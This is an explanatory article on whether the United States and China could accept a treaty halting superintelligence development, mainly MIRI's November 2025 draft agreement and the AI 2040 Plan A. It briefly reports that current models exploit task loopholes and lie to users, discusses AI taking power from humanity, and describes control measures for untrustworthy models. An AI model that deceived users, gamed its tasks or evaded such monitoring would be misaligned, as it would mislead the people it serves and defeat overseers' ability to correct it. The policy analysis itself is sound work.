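# Whether the United States and China could accept a superintelligence halt treaty drafted by advocates

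## What a halt treaty is and why acceptance is doubted

A halt treaty is a binding agreement between states to stop developing artificial intelligence (AI) before it reaches superintelligence, either for a fixed time or until the parties have met stated conditions. No such treaty exists, but since 2023 researchers and campaign groups outside government have published several proposals, some of them complete drafts with articles and definitions. All of them need the participation of the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and few people expect the two governments to agree.

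### Superintelligence, compute and FLOP

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human ability across those tasks. Several leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is much broader than what treaty drafters mean by the term.

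Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. To train a model, chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

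Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second. Several blueprints would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s working at half their peak speed would reach that total in a little over three weeks, while sixteen would need four years. Large-scale training therefore takes big clusters of expensive, specialised chips, which is why most drafters write their limits in terms of compute.

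An AI model's capability depends on training methods as well as compute. As researchers find better methods, the same capability takes fewer operations to reach. This algorithmic progress has been fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP of training today would take about a ninth of that in two years.

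### Why advocates want to stop beforehand

The case for a halt rests mainly on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They and their colleagues argue that the problem is far from solved. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules engineers write line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in circumstances unlike those it trained in. Current models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. People can survive and correct such failures in a weak system, but they might not get the chance if a system were capable enough to take power from humanity.

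Scher and colleagues give several reasons for halting early rather than waiting until the danger is plain. Developers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so governments that set the limit close to the danger could overshoot it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more invasive controls. AI that can do AI research might also shorten the last stretch before superintelligence to months or a few years. They would therefore stop development before AGI capable of such research appears, not merely before superintelligence.

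People disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. *Designing the DIP*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls the development of superintelligence the greatest threat to the survival of the species. AI researchers are more divided. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks, while most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues reply that even 10 percent is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear plants. They add that a halt could appeal to people who do not fear an AI takeover, because it would also slow mass unemployment, misuse and the destabilising of relations between the great powers.

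### The blueprints

Six proposals make up most of the literature.

- In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty built on a global compute cap. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and set up an international agency with the power to move the line.
- ControlAI, which Miotti founded, followed in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*. It is a plan in three phases, starting with national laws and moving on to international institutions, and it aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
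- The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, promotes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Presidents Trump and Xi to sign one, with limits that would apply only when models come close to posing a global threat.
- *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are neither policymakers nor versed in international law.
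- The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues dates from November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts both large training runs and some AI research, potentially for decades.
- *AI 2040: Plan A* appeared in July 2026. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, the nonprofit describes a scenario in which action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

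The drafters disagree about how long a halt could last. The MIRI team would keep its halt in place until alignment research has a years-long record of success. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive eventually and wants time to prepare. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the project's position as slowing the technology down because people cannot hold it off forever.

They also have to turn a fear about the future into a rule that a court or an inspector could apply. The draft that accompanied the book defines ASI as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that, so the draft includes a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to create ASI. In practice, the FLOP threshold serves as the definition. The 2023 treaty and both MIRI-linked texts set it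 at 10^24, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. They would therefore stop companies from training new models at a scale already routine in 2023, though the MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models.

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, after the book's draft and before the MIRI agreement. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump strategist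 Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The statement is a single sentence and does not specify who would enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one answer to that question.

### Why the United States and China decide the matter

A halt works only if it covers everyone who could otherwise continue development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments are therefore the only pair that could delay development for long, and Scher and colleagues expect that together they could get nearly everyone else to join the halt or prevent them from continuing.

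Later estimates of the American lead are similar. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of capability from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In September 2026, Volz and Metz reported in the *New York Times* article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months.

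*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reported a much smaller-sounding gap in October: around 3 percent in performance, the lowest on record. A few percent in test scores can still amount to many months of work. In December 2025 the strongest Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, only 6 percent below the 154 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but OpenAI's o3 had already passed 145 that April.

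The gap in compute is larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity and writes that the gap is still widening because American export controls keep China from getting the best chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. China's advantage is electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200.

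Even so, China would be an important party to a halt, because a country that is far behind in the race can still have many times the compute needed to break a treaty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, updated in November 2026, lists a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At half its peak speed, that site could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours.

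### The four steps of acceptance

"Accepting" a treaty covers four acts: agreeing to negotiate, signing, making the treaty binding at home, and complying with it. Governments often stop partway. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998, but no president sent it to the Senate. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights the same year but has not ratified it.

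A government that negotiates a treaty commits itself to very little, although it concedes that the subject is open to bargaining. By signing, it signals that it intends to be bound. If the treaty needs ratification, the government binds itself later, by ratifying the treaty through its domestic legal process.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent before the president can ratify a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. A president can avoid that requirement with an executive agreement, which rests either on ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress or on the president's own powers. An agreement that rests on the president's powers alone is quick to make, but a successor can drop it almost as quickly, which is a drawback for a halt meant to last decades.

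China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties with other countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then acts on its decision. The committee has about 170 members and legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions. The State Council can approve lesser agreements by itself. A halt treaty would restrict a major industry and admit foreign inspectors, so it would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

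Each government would have to restrain its own companies, laboratories and armed forces indefinitely, through changes of leadership and crises that have nothing to do with AI. The 2023 draft lets a state withdraw on six months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A party that resumes forbidden development, secretly or openly, while the others hold back is said to commit "breakout".

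### The four objections

The incentive to race is the most common reason given for doubting that the two governments would accept a halt. If AI brings military and economic dominance, each government does better by continuing to develop it, whatever the other does. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, telling a hearing that the country with the best models and infrastructure will probably win the century as well as the AI race. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, has argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. A halt would require the United States to give up its lead and China to stop while still behind.

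Volz and Metz describe a deep mutual suspicion between the two countries, which is another reason to doubt that they would accept a treaty. Either government might suspect the other of signing to slow its rival down, and Beijing, already subject to American chip controls, could see a limit on compute as another such control. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips.

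Leaders who wanted a treaty would still have to win support for it at home. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of the country's output. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. In China, the state is counting on AI to advance manufacturing, and Freedom Frequency cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about the technology, more than double the American share.

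The last objection is that each party would struggle to verify that the others were keeping the agreement. States have long watched one another with satellites, sensors and spies, which treaty lawyers call national technical means. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, in which one party can have another's site checked at short notice. Both methods work best on large, distinctive targets. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same as one that runs permitted models, and a research team can work on better algorithms in any office. As methods improve, a dangerous project also needs fewer chips and becomes easier to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, if this trend continued unchecked, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough.

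## MIRI's draft agreement and what it would cost each government

The agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 has fifteen articles, each with commentary on its precedents. Scher and colleagues present it as an example, call its numbers best guesses and leave much of the detail to unwritten annexes. They expect that real governments would split its contents across several agreements. It is still specific enough to treat as an offer to Washington and Beijing, and most of what each would have to give up follows from its terms.

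### Limits on training

Each party would agree not to develop superintelligence or permit any activity that materially advances towards it. In practice, the limits depend on the total FLOP used in a training run.

| Training run | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Up to two years' work for 16 H100s |
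| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | A tenth of the limit for a new model |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100 as the 16-bit arithmetic normally used to rate the chip. In post-training, developers refine a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data. The draft also counts any further work on models that existed before the agreement as post-training. Developers have released many of those models for anyone to download and can't recall them, so the drafters try to stop people from improving them much.

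Anyone planning a training run in the middle band would first have to submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate to the Coalition Technical Body, a new international staff. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless one of the two governments objected.

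The cap is strict compared with models already in use. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, is at about four times the cap, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, is at about five times. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the agreement, puts about 30 above 10^25. Existing laws set much higher thresholds and don't forbid training above them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 starts at 10^26.

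MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low cap partly by the difficulty of predicting when a model will become dangerous and partly by the expectation that methods will improve before any agreement takes effect. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 each year, compared with the factor of three cited in the draft. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10^22 a year from now, barely above the monitoring threshold.

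A government that signed would therefore have to expect the limits to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower them at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

### Chips and research

Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Each government would hand over a register of its chips, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Factories making AI chips would have to accept monitoring or stop production, and the two governments could cap yearly output.

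One critic thought a limit of 16 chips was too low and asked why it could not be 64. By this critic's figures, the largest training runs of late 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match. A member of the MIRI team replied that the cluster limit has to fit the 10^24 FLOP cap, which is 500 times lower than those runs.

The draft also restricts research, because limits on compute would not stay effective for long if methods kept improving. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. The draft would also ban funding, teaching or publishing the research that had to stop. Applied research in fields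 such as medicine and materials science would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

### The council, the use of force and withdrawal

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, and each member could veto that body's decisions. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, without a vote by the other parties.

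An earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November text instead leaves much of the checking to the American and Chinese governments and their intelligence services, with the technical body as coordinator. That is probably easier for two great powers to accept, since neither would depend on a foreign institution to know whether the other was complying.

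The parties would normally respond to a violation first with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. The others would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

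These provisions would work better against a weak outsider than against either leading party. As drafted, a challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so either government could block one on its own territory. It could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence and, if sanctions failed, on force against a nuclear-armed state.

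A party could withdraw on the same grounds as in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, but with 12 months' notice instead of six. Unusually, it would also have to use that time to give up or permanently disable all its clusters above the 16-chip limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that wanted to leave to resume the race would therefore have to dismantle its AI industry first. If a state that had withdrawn later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could still attack its facilities.

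The agreement might not stop a country that decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger barriers, such as switches inside each country's data centres that would let the other country shut the centres down permanently, but do not include these barriers in the draft.

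### What the United States would give up and gain

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, opening some paths to authoritarian abuse, surrendering the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Most of these drawbacks would affect both countries, but only the United States would give up its lead.

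Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States would keep its lead in AI at first but lose the ability to extend it. American companies could go on running their existing models, and Chinese companies could not train bigger ones to overtake them. Both countries would train under the same cap, so the United States could use its advantage in compute to run more copies of existing models but not to train better ones.

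The draft's protections for secrets are weaker than they appear. Inspectors could not take data out of a training site, and the technical body would have to protect what it saw from copying. But another article requires that body to pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered. An American company seeking approval for a medium-sized run might reasonably fear that its training code would reach the Chinese government. Military and intelligence data centres would get lighter physical inspection and more automated checks, though Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

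The agreement would hurt the industry in more ways than banning new frontier models. Nvidia could still sell chips but could not design better ones, and much of the spending on data centres is based on the expectation that models will keep improving. If the government took control of private chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners. Restrictions on publishing research would raise a free-speech question that the Supreme Court has never settled. The Court might have settled it in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

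In return, Washington would get inspectors inside Chinese data centres and a veto over every Chinese training run above 10^22 FLOP and over sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The veto over equipment sales, together with the ban on research into chip fabrication, could keep Chinese chipmakers behind their foreign rivals for as long as the agreement lasted.

### What China would give up and gain

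That freeze on chipmaking may be the term that would hurt China most. China has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, and it would have to stop improving its own while they still lag behind foreign ones. It would also give up the chance to overtake the United States in AI.

Declaring its chips would also be awkward for Beijing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China in violation of American export controls. Beijing would have to find these chips and report them to a body that shares its information with Washington.

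Under the draft, each party would protect whistleblowers, including officials, who report a violation to the technical body or to another government. Confidentiality agreements could not bind them, their own government could not punish them, and other parties would offer them asylum. Both countries would find this uncomfortable, since a whistleblower from a secret military project would be giving state secrets to a rival. The change would be especially large for China, which tightly controls such disclosures.

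The agreement would also have a large gap if it excluded Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to anything that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

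China would gain a seat equal to America's on a council that cannot act without its agreement, and a veto over American training runs. It might also get better access to chips, because the draft's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties, the opposite of current American policy. But this would not oblige Washington to lift its export controls, so Chinese negotiators would probably want a separate promise to lift them.

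Both governments could keep using present-day AI and would control who else could have the hardware. Countries that did not join could not normally buy AI chips from members. The largest benefit is protection from a catastrophe that would strike both countries, but its value to each government depends on how likely that government thinks the catastrophe is. Leaders who consider it remote would see the draft as a long list of sacrifices.

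### Why the drafters reject a cheaper plan

Scher and colleagues discuss several less demanding agreements. One would limit large training runs but leave research alone. They object that a single discovery can undo such a limit. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

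Another possibility is to monitor only newly made chips, which will soon outnumber existing ones. MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. MIRI also doesn't want to rely on AI systems to solve the alignment problem quickly, because early systems might not be capable enough and more capable ones might not be trustworthy.

MIRI is less firm about how long the halt should last. It concedes that about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argues that this might also be too short, and that leaders who had prepared for a long halt could always end it early. MIRI also rejects a stricter plan in which governments would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses.

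The argument is fairly strong on what would stop superintelligence. It is less useful to a government that is only moderately worried and would rather accept some remaining danger than take on the burdens of the whole package.

### The missing political will and the staged path

The drafters write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, but they believe that leaders who understood the danger would act. MIRI later added that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, and suggested that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed policymakers could produce it. It gave no estimate of how likely that is.

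An appendix to the draft describes four stages leading up to the agreement.

1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Each country starts to track its own chips, and research on verification begins.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering hardware and data centre locations but not the models themselves, and notify each other before major training runs.
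3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking them.
4. They turn the results into a formal agreement and carry it out.

In two later stages, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and eventually builds it safely. Scher and colleagues call the whole sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The early stages are attractive mainly because they require little that either government would find painful. Nearly all the burdens come between the third and fourth stages, when the parties would have to stop frontier training and open their data centres, and governments could complete the first two stages and go no further.

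The appendix also has little on the domestic steps. None of the fifteen articles covers ratification or specifies when the agreement would enter into force. The drafters prefer "agreement" to "treaty", a choice one MIRI team member called mostly rhetorical. A critic objected that the word might lead American readers to think the president could conclude the deal alone. The critic thought Congress would more likely have to approve it by ordinary legislation, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement.

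### Responses to the draft

There is no public record of an American or Chinese official responding directly to the draft. Most responses have come from AI governance researchers and participants in online forums about AI risk, several of whom share the drafters' fears but doubt the proposed remedy.

On withdrawal, one critic asked why a superpower would hand over power it could never take back, and how a worried president would sell this to sceptical politicians and business leaders. A MIRI author answered that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it had drafted. The draft assumes that at least some leaders are already very worried. Staying out would then be unattractive, because a country outside the agreement would either lack chips or risk having others disrupt its projects. This answers the question for a smaller country but is less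 convincing for the United States or China, because no coalition could exclude either of them without the other's determined support.

One reader objected to the research restrictions on different grounds, describing them as a committee that decides what counts as research towards AGI and then bans it, and asked where the boundary would lie. A MIRI author conceded that the team had no good answers on the details. MIRI has since published a paper on verifying research restrictions, but says the paper focuses more on technical questions than on law and institutional design. A corporate lawyer has warned more generally that companies would find ways to comply with the letter of an AGI ban while defeating its purpose. A ban on work that "materially advances" towards superintelligence would be vulnerable to this. Another commentator argued that states will accept a global authority only if its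 mandate is very narrow, but the draft gives its technical body fairly broad power to redefine forbidden research.

Researchers who prefer a controlled slowdown objected that the restrictions would also hold back alignment research, which benefits from experiments on capable models. They reported that such agreements often broke down in simulations, which makes it risky to count on one holding for decades. A defender of the draft replied that the governing body could approve extra compute for safety experiments. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but either government can veto them, so they may be hard to rely on.

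In the broadest attack on AI treaties of this kind, one critic argues that international law cannot prevent extinction at all, because powerful states ignore agreements when their interests change. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for the nuclear warheads on Ukrainian territory, and twenty years later it annexed Crimea. The critic adds that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because careful companies in democracies would obey it while authoritarian states cheated. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention that banned it.

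Others replied that law can be useful even when enforcement is imperfect. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, but not until 21 years after it joined the NPT. They also asked who should decide what happens with AI, if not the leaders of the great powers. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the parties to former enemies who form a military alliance against a common threat, so compliance rests more on self-interest than on respect for law.

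That comparison answers part of the objection. States do keep alliances that serve them, but only while they agree about the threat. The critic's point about enforcement also still holds, because under the council's unanimity rule neither the United States nor China has a formal remedy against the other unless both accept it.

### Whether the text matters to negotiators

Another argument, made by a supporter of a treaty, is that talks can start before the terms are clear. Governments that share a goal can work out the rules as they negotiate, as they did in a long series of nuclear treaties. By contrast, the World Health Organization's members, who began discussing a pandemic agreement in 2021, wanted different things from it, from vaccine access to stronger supply chains, and ended up with few firm commitments. On this view, it is too early to claim that China or the United States would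 "never agree", because neither has revealed what it would refuse or what concessions it might want in exchange.

The same writer predicts that MIRI's draft will fail and will not determine what any real treaty contains. A reader disagreed about the need for drafts, arguing that governments want to know what they are negotiating for before talks begin, and that most proposals to stop AI development contain terms that some party would reject.

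Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their wording. They want measures ready when leaders decide to act, a modest and plausible aim. A draft also exposes choices that a call for a halt can easily leave out, such as whether China may veto an inspection in China and what happens to a country's chips when it leaves the agreement.

So far, the text has had more influence on other drafters than on governments. A separate proposal examines how other countries could form a coalition and use trade restrictions to press the United States and China into a halt. It cites Articles IV to IX of the MIRI agreement as one set of rules on training, chips and research that such a coalition could promote.

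## The AI 2040 proposal for a pause that ends

MIRI's draft would stop AI development without setting a date to resume it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* instead proposes that the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down and open their research to each other. They would let AI improve until it matches the best human experts, pause there from about 2035, and go on to superintelligence in 2040.

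Thomas Larsen led the project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit, has defended it in long interviews. The team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Because Plan A is a recommendation, its American government makes good choices throughout, while China and everyone else act as the team expects they would. The scenario therefore contains an argument that Beijing might accept such a deal, but no evidence that Washington would propose one.

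### From the 2029 agreement to 2040

In the scenario, AI is the leading issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options. Plan D, the default, is to race at full speed. Plan C gives up a few months of the lead over China for the sake of safety, and Plan B adds sabotage or other pressure to hold China back. Plan S shuts development down. Plan A needs a president who will let Beijing check American compliance. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that talks with China fail in the scenario's versions of Plans B, C and D because Washington won't allow those checks.

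The blogger Scott Alexander describes the opening steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and Chinese governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Next they trace the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and manufacturers' sales records lead to many of the others. Nearly all the chips then go to licensed sites that inspectors from both countries can enter. Within a year or two, other countries with significant AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join a group called the Consortium.

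AI 2040 estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to get ready, so a government that wanted it in 2029 would have to start paying for it well before then.

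In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models at the monitored sites, below a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. By the mid-2030s, AI matches top human professionals in practically every field and is faster and cheaper, and the governments stop raising the ceiling. They then put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on the alignment problem. Safety at this stage depends mainly on what researchers call control, meaning guarded buildings, slow network connections and constant monitoring by AIs from other companies and countries, so that even an untrustworthy model could do little harm. AI 2040 doesn't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence.

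In the AI 2040 proposal, researchers become confident around 2040 that the AIs are aligned. Governments then give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In the AI 2040 scenario, the economy still grows quickly during the slowdown, by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on compute. Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A citizens' dividend supports everyone else, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjustment for falling prices. These numbers are among the shakiest in the plan. One reader commented that the authors understood software but not how people design robots, make chips or put up buildings. If growth were closer to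 normal, the two governments could still slow AI down, but they would have much less to offer the people who lost by it.

### Open research under national regulators

Plan A has no global regulator, though Kokotajlo says many readers think it does. Each government would regulate its own companies. Data centres that train models would publish their activity in real time, including each model's design and the methods used to train and align it. The models would stay private so that a terrorist could not download one and strip out its safeguards. Data centres that serve customers would also stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training.

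Kokotajlo prefers publication to inspection because inspectors can be few in number, lack expertise or be easily misled, and a company could misbehave between their visits. A rival company reading the logs would have the skill to spot a dangerous experiment and a reason to report it. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He considers full transparency the part of Plan A that governments are least likely to adopt.

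The deal would lock in American companies' advantage in chips but end their advantage in methods. Kokotajlo calls the loss a serious concession to China and one reason Beijing might agree. He is open to changing the terms, and suggests that American negotiators who found them too generous could ask for something else in return.

Open research also carries a technical risk. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion warned that someone could publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A tries to slow the search for such methods, partly through regulation and partly by making companies publish their discoveries, which reduces what they gain from making them. Another participant said that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has accepted that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

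A sceptic in the same discussion imagined how that might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on making chatbots smoother, and academics suspect that the method also makes models smarter. By the time American regulators have raised it with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants an international crisis over a disputed test score. The sceptic doubted that governments could cut the pace of progress in methods by more than half this way.

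The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint, that Plan A explains at length how to make compute visible but contains no decision procedures. Kokotajlo's example supports this. Suppose that a Chinese company develops AI that learns continuously on the job, which could break existing safety methods, and the Chinese regulator approves it. Under Plan A, Washington could only protest, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy China's new data centres if it were frightened enough. Neither government would have the veto over the other's training runs that MIRI's draft gives them.

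### Data centres built to be destroyed

The last resort exists because Plan A lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. If the agreement collapsed after several years, perhaps in a conflict over Taiwan, both countries would resume racing with far more compute than they had at the start. Kokotajlo guessed in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare that ten times the compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the compute about ten times as fast. At the tenfold speed, a final stretch that would have taken a year in 2029 might take little more than a month.

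The AI 2040 proposal is designed to return both sides to roughly where they began if the deal collapses. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country, so either government could switch off the other's new data centres. If the governments distrusted such a device, the United States could instead build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China could build its own in Canada. Each could easily seize the other's sites, and the owners would presumably wreck their chips before losing them. Kokotajlo recommends both methods because he wants the compute to be easy to destroy without missiles landing near American or Chinese cities, which could start a world war.

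In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could volunteer if Canada or Mongolia refused, and that a country with no AI industry might welcome the money and influence. Friedman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's weapons can survive a first strike, whereas data centres within a rival's reach could not survive one. A false alarm might therefore push a government to act before it lost them.

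Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries about the opposite failure, in which no government carries out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres. A government that did so would expect to lose its own, and with them a growing part of its economy. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines a future president who, after some real progress on alignment, lets American companies start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Other governments doubt that it is safe but won't ruin their economies to stop it. He argues that the world would still be better prepared than it is now. Even so, the threat becomes less credible as the deal succeeds, because each year of growth increases what a government would lose by carrying it out.

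Davidson would prefer to ban new data centres and let methods improve, because if that agreement broke down, anyone who resumed the race would need time to build more compute. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but defends his own version. He argues that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that new methods are more likely than extra hardware to break existing safety techniques, and that spare compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient designs.

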